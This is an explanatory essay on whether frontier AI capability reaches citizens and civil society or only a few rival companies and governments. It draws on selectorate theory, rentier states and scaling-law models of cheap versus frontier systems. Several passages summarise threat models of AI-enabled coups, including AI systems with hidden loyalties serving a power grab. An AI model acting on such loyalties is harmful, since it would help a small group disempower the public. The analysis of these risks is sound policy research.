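# Who Gets Frontier AI Capability: The Public or a Few Powerful Organisations

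## What it means for AI capability to spread, and to whom

Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from its first holder to others who can use it. Suppose a company trains a system that can read every deed, court filing and planning application in a city and work out who really owns each building. Within a few months, five rival companies and two governments can do the same. The capability might stop there, or it might also reach a local newspaper, a tenants' union and a ten-person building firm. Measuring how long the first company was the only holder would give the same result in both cases, even though the tenants' union can find out who its members' landlord is only in the second.

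Whether the quick spread of AI capability is good news depends on who receives it, though people who worry that AI will concentrate power often welcome it.

*Frontier capability* means what the strongest AI systems can do at a given date, including systems not released to the public. Unreleased systems matter because companies already use some models only internally, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *Broad diffusion* is the spread of this capability to citizens, civil society and small firms in a form they can use, while *elite diffusion* is its spread mainly to a few other large companies and governments.

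Many real cases will fall between the two, so it helps to count seven recipient groups separately: the developer itself, rival developers, governments, large firms, small firms, civil society (newspapers, unions, charities) and individuals. The developer is included because access inside a company can be as uneven as access outside it. A chief executive, for example, may be able to use systems that most of the staff never see.

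### How a capability gets out

Developers have more choices than fully open or fully closed release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted these choices into six levels, from a model nobody outside the developer can access to one with everything published, and described a tension along the whole scale between avoiding concentrated power and limiting misuse. Three routes matter most for who ends up with a capability.

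With *paid access to a hosted model*, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and sells the answers. Customers type into a chat window or connect their own software through an interface called an API, and they pay by subscription or by the amount of text the model handles. They need no special hardware, so a ten-person firm can start the same day. However, *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) points out that these customers have little say over updates and depend on access that the provider can change. The provider also chooses its customers. For example, Anthropic offered no commercial access to its Claude models in China, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

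*Open weights* work differently. A trained model is a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone with the hardware may download and run it. Nobody can recall the file afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible. The hardware for the largest models is expensive, however. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated what it cost in early 2025 to run two of the strongest open-weight models in-house. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before servers, even with its numbers stored at reduced precision. DeepSeek v3 came to $256,000. Both models are old now, but the figures suggest why a tenants' union would not run one itself. It can still benefit, because other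 companies may host the same file and sell access to it, and because some much smaller models run on a personal computer.

*Distillation* means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, includes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

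Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, but they object when rivals do it. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* also names DeepSeek and Moonshot, this time for distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to AsiaOne, a US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. Distillation can't fully copy the original model, and doing it at scale takes chips and engineers, so its direct beneficiaries are rival developers. Anyone else, such as a newspaper,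 gains only if the distilled model then goes on sale or its developer publishes the weights.

### Five things "it has spread" can mean

A headline that a capability has spread may describe any of five situations. Here is the tenants' union in each of them:

1. The capability *exists outside its first holder*. A rival company's system can now read the city's records too.
2. The union *may use it*. No law, licence or approval list keeps the union out. Under *restricted access*, where a developer or a government approves each organisation that gets the model, one might.
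3. The union *can afford it*, which means enough of it to read all forty thousand filings and not just forty.
4. The union *does use it*. Somebody there has the time, knows what to ask and trusts the answers enough to act on them.
5. The union *gains leverage*, meaning the ability to impose a cost on powerful actors, or withhold something they need, and so to win concessions. The landlord fixes the boilers.

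A group can overcome one barrier to using AI and still be stopped by another. Research on the "digital divide" found this long ago with computers and the internet, and Sharp and colleagues apply the lesson to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They use "structural availability" to mean that an agent is on the market, legal, and supported by the necessary infrastructure. An agent is accessible to a particular person if they can use it despite its price, the language it works in, or their own lack of practice. Solaiman and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between "available" and "accessible" models. Non-use doesn't prove exclusion, however, because some people and organisations decline to use AI for ethical or practical reasons.

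Two users who can afford the same model can still differ greatly in *intensity of use*, which is how much AI computation each can afford to run. Sharp and colleagues count the number of agents as a dimension of inequality separate from how good each agent is, because somebody who runs a great many at once is directing something close to a workforce. But near-identical agents tend to duplicate each other's work, so the thousandth copy may add little unless the copies differ and somebody coordinates them well.

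The step from use to leverage has the least evidence behind it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early findings that when AI agents of unequal ability negotiate, the weaker one predictably loses. If that holds up, a union whose agent negotiates with a landlord's better agent could end up worse off than when people did the negotiating, even though both sides now have AI. It may not hold up, since one of the four works cited for the claim is Sharp and colleagues' own paper, which sets out a framework and includes no experiment. The same passage also raises the more hopeful possibility that agents could loosen online platforms' hold over their users.

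### Why fast diffusion looks reassuring

Here, a *counter-indicator* is an observation that lowers the estimated risk that AI is concentrating power. Fast diffusion counts as one because of an argument about what happens without it. A full version of that argument is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to seize a state.

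They have in mind AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, able to beat the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy. They argue that if everyone had such systems, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. The danger comes from *exclusive access*, where a few people have these abilities and others have nothing close.

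They expect access to narrow both between AI projects and within them. Training costs will rise until only the largest projects can pay, the first project to automate AI research may pull far ahead, and a government may merge the projects on security grounds. Within a project, developers will restrict access to the most dangerous abilities, but a chief executive or a head of state may be able to demand an exemption. Many researchers now have access to the strongest models because they need them to do their jobs. Once AI systems do the research, projects will no longer have to give those people access.

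By the same argument, a takeover is less likely if rivals match each new ability within months, because one of its conditions, a project pulling far ahead, is missing.

Later definitions of the problem can be read the same way. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the extreme case as one where AI lets a single actor or small group severely disempower the majority in a way that becomes entrenched. Their list of mechanisms starts with "asymmetric software access", where only one or a few actors can use the most advanced systems, followed by unequal access to chips and data centres. If unequal access is a mechanism of concentration, more equal access ought to be evidence against it. 80,000 Hours describes this as one hopeful possibility, in which enough commercial competition keeps giving consumers smarter models and differences in ability between people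 might even out.

Official and expert bodies cite similar evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "de-centralizing power" among the benefits of open-weight models, which it estimates are only several months behind the best closed ones. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, treats falling prices and repeated changes of leader among language models as early signs of competition, but warns that the wider AI supply chain still carries structural risks. Competition between sellers is valuable, but customers can get low prices without gaining any power over the sellers.

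Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are surely right that it would be worse for one developer to have a secret lead of years than for several to reach the same level within months of each other.

### The missing step

In Forethought's reassuring case, *everyone* has the capability. The evidence usually on offer is that several rivals have it.

Those are different claims. Five companies with equally good hacking tools can watch one another, which makes it harder for any one of them to seize power. But that doesn't directly help the newspaper, and all five may grow stronger at the public's expense. The report recommends extending access well beyond rival companies, by making general intellectual and strategic abilities public wherever that is safe and otherwise sharing them with a range of trusted outsiders, including auditors, legislators from more than one party, journalists, civil society groups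 and academics. It adds that access can remain exclusive even when a model is shared, if only a few have the computing power needed to get the best out of it. The report also warns that an AI workforce that obeys only the head of an institution, or systems with hidden loyalties, could serve a coup even where several companies have similar models.

Stead and Hobbs give a more direct counterexample. A developer makes its AI widely available and many people use it, but power still concentrates because the market's structure lets the developer capture almost all the economic benefit.

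There is also reason to expect capabilities to spread quickly, whether or not power does. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models a system's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on computing power for training. Better chips and algorithms improve the performance that a given sum buys each year, which the paper calls the *performance effect*. They also make any given level of performance cheaper to reach, which it calls the *access effect*. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If everyone gets the improvements equally, smaller developers can afford last year's frontier performance while the biggest spender uses the same improvements to stay ahead.

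Some exceptions to the model favour latecomers and others favour leaders. Where a task has a ceiling, latecomers catch up, since a system that reads a deed perfectly leaves nothing to improve. In direct contests, such as a court case between a tenants' union and its landlord, a slight edge can win most of the gains. Pilz and colleagues suggest that trading and law may be contests of this kind.

Rapid spread among developers is thus weak evidence that power is dispersing, because it would also occur if power were collecting in a handful of organisations that keep pace with each other. Better evidence would be how long after rival developers the newspaper gets the ability, whose permission it needs, how much of it the union can afford to run, and whether the landlord ever has to give way.

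## Why rivals can share a capability while ordinary people lose power

In October 1945, about ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb* described how a few powers could match one another weapon for weapon while everyone beneath them grew weaker. Orwell thought the most urgent question was how hard an atomic bomb is to make, and that the newspapers had skipped it while printing plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons.

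Orwell argued that, with some exceptions, rulers tend to become despots when the dominant weapon is costly or hard to build, and ordinary people have a chance against them when it is cheap and simple. Almost any country could produce flintlock muskets, and Orwell thought they made the American and French revolutions possible. Breech-loading rifles were more complicated, but they were cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgarians and Moroccans could fight for independence and sometimes win. Tanks, battleships and bombers need heavy industry, and by Orwell's count the number of states able to fight a major war fell from five in 1939 to three in 1945.

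The atomic bomb looked even harder to build. Orwell expected the Soviet Union to have one within a few years. He thought the two or three nuclear powers would more likely agree tacitly never to use the bomb on each other, and threaten only people who couldn't hit back, than fight the bigger and bloodier wars many people expected. The powers would then be equals, unable to conquer one another, and everybody else would have lost the ability to revolt. This is elite diffusion, in which the bomb spreads to more states without making anyone outside them freer.

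Orwell was right that nuclear states would reach a stand-off, but wrong that the bomb would leave ordinary people unable to revolt. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and no nuclear power has used one on another. Yet India became independent in 1947, and most of the European colonial empires had gone within thirty years. France tested its own bomb in 1960 and still left Algeria in 1962. A government can't collect taxes, run a railway or police a city with an atomic bomb. Governments still needed people for those jobs, and those people could refuse. So the price of a weapon seems to matter less than whether its owners can do without everybody else. AI is a particular worry because it might eventually do the work of tax collectors and police officers as well as soldiers.

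### When rulers stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why governments and economies serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and governments and economies need people in order to function. The paper argues that this need may matter more than deliberate steering, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

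States have traditionally needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, treat this need as a major cause of responsive government. A ruler who wants productive workers has to build schools, and one who wants a motivated mass army may have to grant political rights. Even a dictator needs people willing to work for the secret police.

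AI could remove these needs one at a time. If machines do most of the work, most tax revenue comes from the profits they generate rather than from wages, so a government loses little revenue when it neglects its schools. If machines also do the policing and fighting, nobody is left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance lets the state stop protests before they start. AI may also replace the civil servants and judges who once softened bad rules. Even if parliament repeals nothing and people keep voting, the government would have less to lose by ignoring them.

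The closest real examples are *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Resource-rich countries tend to do badly by their people, which economists call the *resource curse*. Some writers on AI expect a similar *intelligence curse*, in which governments and companies that earn their money from AI lose their reason to invest in people.

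Oil states differ a lot in how well they provide for their people, though. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that threats of revolt pushed the rulers of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to buy people off with generous welfare. Oman's rulers didn't need their subjects' taxes but still had to fear a revolt, and an automated army might remove that fear too.

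Competition between rivals won't necessarily slow ordinary people's loss of power, and it may speed it up. A company that insists on human approval for every decision could lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that has automated both. Kulveit and colleagues count these pressures among the main causes of that loss. Five equally capable rivals might each feel forced to automate jobs that a secure monopolist would have left to people.

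Suppose a ruler's economy produces 100 units a year, and a general strike would reduce output by 60. The ruler would concede up to 60 units to avoid the strike. After automation, the same strike reduces output by only 10, so the strikers can win at most 10. Now suppose there are two rival rulers with identical machines and economies. If workers in all three countries strike together, the total loss is 30 out of 300, but each ruler still loses only 10 and has no reason to concede more.

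Rivals could help workers by bidding for them. Suppose a ruler would have lost 60 from a strike before automation and would lose only 10 now. If a ruler with no competitors gives workers half of that loss, they used to get 30 and now get 5. Three rulers competing for the same workers might push the 5 up towards 10, but no higher, because the workers' labour is now worth at most 10 to any of them.

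This calculation leaves out growth. If automation also raised output to 1,000, a strike that stopped a tenth of it would reduce output by 100, and workers might win more goods than ever. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, where people stay rich or get richer but lose influence over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy. Taxing AI and paying everyone an income would help people financially, but it would also give the state leverage over them, because they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

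The calculation also leaves out war. If losing 10 units would let a rival invade, the ruler might give up far more than 10 to end the strike, so the rivalry would help the workers.

Nobody can test the argument directly, because no state has automated itself yet. Workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through much earlier automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may take over the new jobs as well as the old ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This may overestimate AI progress, since a country in the middle of mass unemployment and a political crisis might not keep building data centres on schedule.

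### Whose support keeps a ruler in office

Even now, rulers don't need everybody's support. *Selectorate theory* examines the consequences of how many supporters they do need. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define two groups in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002). The *selectorate*, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, of size W, is the smallest group of those people whose support keeps the leader in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and W depends on the voting rules. In a dictatorship, the winning coalition might be a few dozen generals and party bosses.

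Leaders win support with *public goods*, such as the rule of law, which benefit everyone, and with *private goods*, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to supporters. If a unit of public goods costs p, then x units of public goods plus g units of private goods for each supporter cost

px + Wg.

Private goods therefore get dearer as the coalition grows, and public goods don't.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. If the leader needs only 10 supporters, he can pay them $100 each, which they prefer to the public good. With 100 supporters he can pay only $10 each, so they would rather have the public good. Supporters' preference changes at 50, when each would receive $20.

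In the model, the public does badly when W is small, even though the leader faces a challenger in every round. The challenger also needs only ten supporters, so the two compete for those ten instead of appealing to everybody else. The ten have a reason to stay loyal to the leader, because a challenger may drop them after winning. Their chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is W divided by S, which is 1 in 100 with 10 places and 1,000 eligible people. The leader can therefore pay them quite little to stay loyal and keep the rest.

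An autocrat who depends on a hundred thousand soldiers and police might, with automated forces, need only the few people who control the software. A neighbouring autocrat with the same software would also need only a few people, and the rivalry would give neither of them a new reason to build hospitals. In a democracy, election law sets the number of supporters a leader needs (W), so automation alone doesn't reduce it. W would shrink if people could take charge without winning elections.

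Some evidence comes from countries whose rulers have income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) adds the threat of revolution to a model of how rulers stay in power. Freedoms such as a free press make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also help people organise a revolt. A ruler who faces growing unrest can clamp down and lose some revenue, or can give people more of what they want and hope they calm down. Rulers with oil income or foreign aid lose less by clamping down, because they rely less on taxes.

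Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Their index of freedoms combined civil liberties, the number of radios, the number of general strikes and whether tax revenue data were available. Where unrest was rising and rulers relied on the smallest coalitions, extra oil or aid income equal to 10% of the economy was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation over five years. In countries with large coalitions, the extra income made no significant difference.

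These measures are rough, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their measure of revolutionary threat primitive. Oil income was also associated with fewer freedoms in countries where unrest was falling, which their theory had not predicted. However, oil and aid together had no significant effect in those countries.

Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone raised a more basic objection in 2008, arguing that the tests run by selectorate theory's originators had not properly separated the size of the winning coalition from democracy in general. The originators accepted the criticism of their statistical method but maintained that coalition size still predicts which goods a government provides. Who is right may not matter much to ordinary people, since a ruler has to answer to many people both in a democracy and when the winning coalition is large.

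### How rivals agree to keep others out

Rivals can also reach an agreement. *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2006), later developed into the book *Violence and Social Orders*, begins with what are in effect two neighbouring warlords. Neither can safely disarm, because the other might attack. But fighting ruins the land and labour they both live off, so each can gain by leaving the other's property alone. Peace brings them extra income, which the paper calls *rents*, and both keep the agreement because they would lose this income if they fought. They keep their weapons, partly to balance each other's power and partly to intimidate their own dependants.

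Each additional warlord takes a share of the rents, and with too many of them, the income from peace is no longer enough to deter them from fighting. So the insiders limit entry. They divide trade, offices and religious posts among themselves, and only they may form organisations whose contracts the state will enforce. This gives them a huge advantage over people who can't organise.

North and colleagues call this a *limited access order*. In an *open access order*, anyone may start a company or a political party, and competition helps keep the peace. By their count, only about two dozen countries have become open access orders.

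Competition is common in a limited access order, and it is sometimes lethal. In *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, North, Wallis and colleagues expect elite factions to stay peaceful only most of the time. People outside the elite also benefit from this peace, because even an unfair peace is better for them than constant war.

Suppose three AI companies and two governments have equally strong systems, and any serious fight between them would damage all five. They could divide up customers and territories and agree that nobody else gets the best models. A newcomer who published an equally strong open-weight model would destroy the profits that keep them in the deal, so all five would have a reason to prevent the release. They might also have a sound safety argument for preventing it, which would make their motives hard to judge.

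In a fictional story from 80,000 Hours, the US government puts all the country's AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats. Only people with direct connections to the council or the big AI companies can use the most advanced tools, and most citizens get limited consumer versions.

Limited access orders can break down because the insiders keep reassessing each other's strength, and a shift in the balance can end in civil war. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, suggested in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that rival powers might make such an arrangement last forever by having AI systems enforce a division of resources between them, though she wasn't sure the technology would ever allow it.

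North and colleagues present their theory as the outline of a framework, broad enough to cover both the Roman Empire and modern Chad. It explains how evenly matched rivals could reach a settlement at everyone else's expense, but not how likely AI companies are to do so. Competition law in most rich countries also forbids companies to divide up their customers, so such a bargain would probably need governments to join or tolerate it.

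### The case that rivalry protects the public

James Madison made the classic argument for setting powerful people against each other in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays defending the proposed US constitution. He wanted the members of each branch of government to have the means and the personal motives to resist the others, so that ambition would counteract ambition. This works even if nobody is public-spirited, because a senator who enjoys a senator's powers will resist a president who tries to take them, and citizens benefit as a by-product.

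Sharing the strongest AI among rivals reduces the risk that one group will use exclusive access to seize power. It does less to protect people who hold no office. Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government, and treated rivalry between the branches as an extra precaution. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will stop depending on the people.

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico make the bolder claim that competition within elites gave ordinary people the vote in nineteenth-century Britain. The more familiar explanation is that the rich feared revolution. In their account, when few people could vote, politicians won elections by handing favours to small groups of voters, and the voters who missed out helped to pay for them. With more voters, favours were spread too thinly to win elections, so politicians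 had to offer things that benefited everyone, like sewers and clean water. Most existing voters could therefore prefer a wider franchise. This closely resembles the $1,000 example, except that here the people already in the coalition ask for it to grow.

This case is hard for the pessimists to explain, because the workers didn't have to threaten anybody. Cities were growing, sewers were becoming more valuable, and part of the elite wanted politicians who would build them.

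In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels emphasize property. New commercial and industrial groups grow rich while an older elite still runs the state, and they want a say in government so that the state can't seize what they have earned. They fear the government more than they fear the poor. Today's equivalent might be business owners who profit from AI but have no influence over the companies and governments that control the strongest models.

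Rival elites may win rights for themselves without extending them to everyone else. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class but left most working men without it. Later laws extended the vote further, but by then factories and armies needed large numbers of working men, so it's hard to say how much of that progress came from elite competition alone.

Hadshar argues that most people who are powerful today would also lose from extreme concentration, because a much smaller group would overtake them. They include generals, judges, billionaires outside the AI industry and the heads of the second-best AI companies, all of whom are used to defending their interests. In the interview with Qureshi, she also acknowledged that rival regimes had helped to end past tyrannies. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long contest with states that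 were governed differently.

Selectorate theory supports her more than one might expect. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, leaders would like smaller coalitions, but coalition members generally oppose a purge. The survivors would get bigger rewards, but no member can be sure of surviving, and members would lose much more by being expelled than they would gain by staying. Most of today's elite ought to oppose concentrating power in fewer hands for the same reason, if they see it coming.

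They may not. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979, and six days later he called the country's leading officials to a meeting and announced a plot. He named 68 supposed conspirators one by one, and armed guards led the reluctant ones out. The officials who remained at the end cheered. The regime later executed 22 of those he had named.

80,000 Hours gives similar reasons why elites might fail to stop an AI-driven version. Events may move too fast for them to follow, and people gaining power have good reason to hide it. Even if elites did stop it, they might only keep power where it is now.

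### What public support is worth to a contender

Competition between elites helps the public more when public support does more to help one of them win. In another illustrative calculation, two contenders want a prize worth 100, such as control of a government, and each starts with an even chance. The gain from courting the public is the value of the prize multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning. If public support raises that chance by 0.3, courting the public is worth 100 × 0.3 = 30. If machines do the work instead of people, and public support raises the chance by only 0.02, it is worth 100 × 0.02 = 2.

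Now suppose that courting the public properly, through better services or wider voting rights, costs 15. If both contenders do it, the effects cancel out and each is back to an even chance. On average, after costs, they end up with:

| | Public support adds 0.3 | Public support adds 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither courts the public | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one does | 65 for that one, 20 for the other | 37 for that one, 48 for the other |
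| Both do | 35 each | 35 each |

When public support adds 0.3, each contender does better by courting the public, whatever the other does. So both do it, and the public gets concessions worth 15 from each, although neither cares about the public. This is a good argument for the optimists, but each contender would have 50 instead of 35 if the two could agree to leave the public out. That gives them a motive for the kind of bargain North and colleagues describe.

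When public support adds only 0.02, the rivals don't need a bargain, because each does better by ignoring the public. A third contender with the same machines would ignore the public too.

AI could also make the prize much bigger. If the prize is 1,000, raising the chance of winning by 0.02 is worth 20, which is more than the 15 needed to court the public. Whether this helps the public depends on what people ask for. A fixed amount of free electricity costs the same however large the prize is. But a contender who grants a real share in decisions gives up more as there is more to decide about, and no contender would give up more than a few per cent of the prize for such a small improvement in the odds.

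People could then receive generous handouts from rivals who never share control with them. Hadshar described something close to this for the United States when Qureshi pressed her on why anyone would take the vote away, which she doesn't expect to happen. In her scenario, elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

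### When each side is right

The optimists are right where contenders need something that ordinary people can refuse to give them. In a working democracy this includes votes, however many jobs machines do, as long as elections decide who controls the army, the budget and the government's AI systems. Elsewhere it may be labour, or the obedience of human soldiers. A small contribution can be enough when the contest is close. If two states are so evenly matched that losing a tenth of output would decide a war between them, a strike that could cut output by that much is a serious threat even after automation. So evenly matched rivals may be better for the public than one leader far ahead of the others, but only while the rivals are actually in conflict and the public's choice could change the result.

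They are also right where insiders want public goods for their own benefit. Rich Victorians could catch cholera, and rich people now can catch a new disease or lose their savings in a cyberattack on a bank. They have reason to want protection that covers everybody, regardless of what other people's labour is worth. In Lizzeri and Persico's account, Britain extended the vote as well as building sewers because its politicians were already competing in elections, but a ruler who doesn't face elections can build sewers without extending any rights.

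The pessimists' scenario is at its worst when machines have replaced workers and soldiers, elections no longer settle who is in charge, and rivals find it more profitable to divide the gains than to fight over them. These conditions can arise separately. For example, a state might automate its army long before its economy, and it would then still need taxpayers but have less to fear from them.

Hadshar doesn't think current AI is enough to cause all this. She told Qureshi that if AI had permanently stopped improving in December 2025, she would have expected some concentration of power, but nothing outside the historical range. She worries about systems that can do most or all human work.

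Whether people have secure political rights before that happens may matter a great deal. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil. Its voters could decide how to use the money because they could already dismiss the government that would receive it, and they now share the proceeds through a state fund worth over $1.7 trillion. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies beforehand did not.

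## Choosing the measure: a fixed level of capability or the distance to the strongest

A tenant appealing against an eviction needs an AI system that gets the deadline right, finds a valid legal ground and doesn't make up case law. If the tenant has one, it hardly matters that a bank in another city has a much better one. But when the same tenant negotiates next year's rent, the landlord may also be using an AI system, and the result may depend on whose is better.

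An assessor therefore has to choose between two measures before collecting any data. A *fixed-level measure* records whether each recipient group can meet a set standard, such as drafting a competent appeal or finding the errors in a town's budget. A *relative-distance measure* records how far a group's systems are behind the strongest ones. Relative distance is needed, at least in part, for assessing bargaining, market competition, cyber defence and lawsuits against a better-equipped opponent. The choice of measure can determine the conclusion, because cheap AI can get closer to a fixed standard while falling further behind the strongest systems.

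### Why cheap models might catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a developer who always has $1,000 to train a model with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold a year. They measured performance by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Earlier research on how loss falls with computing power gave them the formula

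L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

where C is the number of calculations that go into training. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing can get below. The small exponent means that extra computing buys less and less: halving the part above the floor takes about 90 times as many calculations.

Both developers also benefit from general progress. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many calculations each year, and that better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as productive. The poor developer's effective computing therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the rich developer's about 14-fold. After t years, the gap between their losses is

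1070 / (3.9^t × C₀)^0.155 − 1070 / (14^t × C₀)^0.155

where C₀ is the computing that $1,000 bought at the start, about 10^20 calculations.

This gap starts at zero, widens to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks as both models approach the floor, to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten the rich developer is spending $336 million on a model. By year twenty it would be spending about $113 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, so its spending would have to slow down long before then. If anything, that would narrow the gap. The timing is less certain than the shape. With an older estimate of the exponent, the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three.

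Gundlach and colleagues warn that a small group could build up influence in those early years, while its lead is large, and might keep that influence after the lead is gone.

Most people never train a model and only pay to use one. For them, the paper expects much faster convergence, because it assumes that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls 9-fold a year, so a fixed budget soon covers the largest model available. Some evidence supports this. On a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (short chunks of text) had closed in on the best models by 2025. But when Gundlach and colleagues held model size fixed instead of price, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call that evidence inconclusive.

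A bigger problem is that loss may be the wrong measure. Gundlach and colleagues doubted that their result would hold for reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, because the model then does more than imitate human text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss be used as a common measure for comparing developers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

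Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress in capability isn't reflected in a base model's loss. Among open-weight reasoning models built on base models with the same loss, scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. So two developers' base models could have the same loss while one developer was well ahead in capability. Ivanov isn't sure the figure applies to closed models.

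### When the gap stays open

A partly overlapping team then worked out when cheap models catch up and when they don't. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a measure *meek* if the cheap model eventually draws level on it, and *mighty* if it never does. Let P(C) be a model's performance when its training takes C calculations, and let the poor and rich developers' effective computing grow a-fold and b-fold each year, with b greater than a and a greater than 1. The measure is meek if

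P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every such a and b and every starting point C₀.

Any measure with a ceiling is meek, provided that more computing never makes performance worse, because both developers approach the same limit. Without a ceiling, a measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C (the proof also needs the growth to be reasonably regular). Log log C grows very slowly, rising by the same small amount each time C is squared, so going from 10^13 calculations to 10^26 adds as much as going from 10^26 to 10^52. Few useful measures are likely to grow more slowly than that, so in practice the main question is whether the measure has a ceiling.

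The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Fogelson and colleagues show this with the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the strongest model's horizon doubles every seven months and that a cheap model follows the same path at about 55% of the speed, with both starting level with GPT-4 in March 2023. Their formulas give these results:

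| Years after the start | Time horizon, strongest model | Time horizon, cheap model | Success on a one-hour task, strongest model | Success on a one-hour task, cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99% | 97% |

After ten years, the better model is barely needed for a one-hour task but essential for a project that would take a person seven years. The figures illustrate the shape of the two curves and aren't forecasts.

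A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion. That is enough for anyone who only wants to beat humans, but the phone still loses to a stronger chess program.

A measure with a ceiling can also hide important differences. A model that is right 99% of the time scores almost the same as one that is right 99.9% of the time, but it makes ten times as many mistakes. This matters little to a person writing one letter to the council, but an insurer handling a million claims would have 10,000 errors to deal with instead of 1,000.

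Both measures matter in cyber defence. Reproducing a known software flaw takes a fixed level of skill, and Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to reach many such thresholds eventually. But an attacker also gains from hitting more targets, moving faster and adapting to the defenders, and none of these has an obvious limit. A charity's safety depends on how its defences compare with the attacks it faces, so an assessor can't judge it from the charity's own AI alone.

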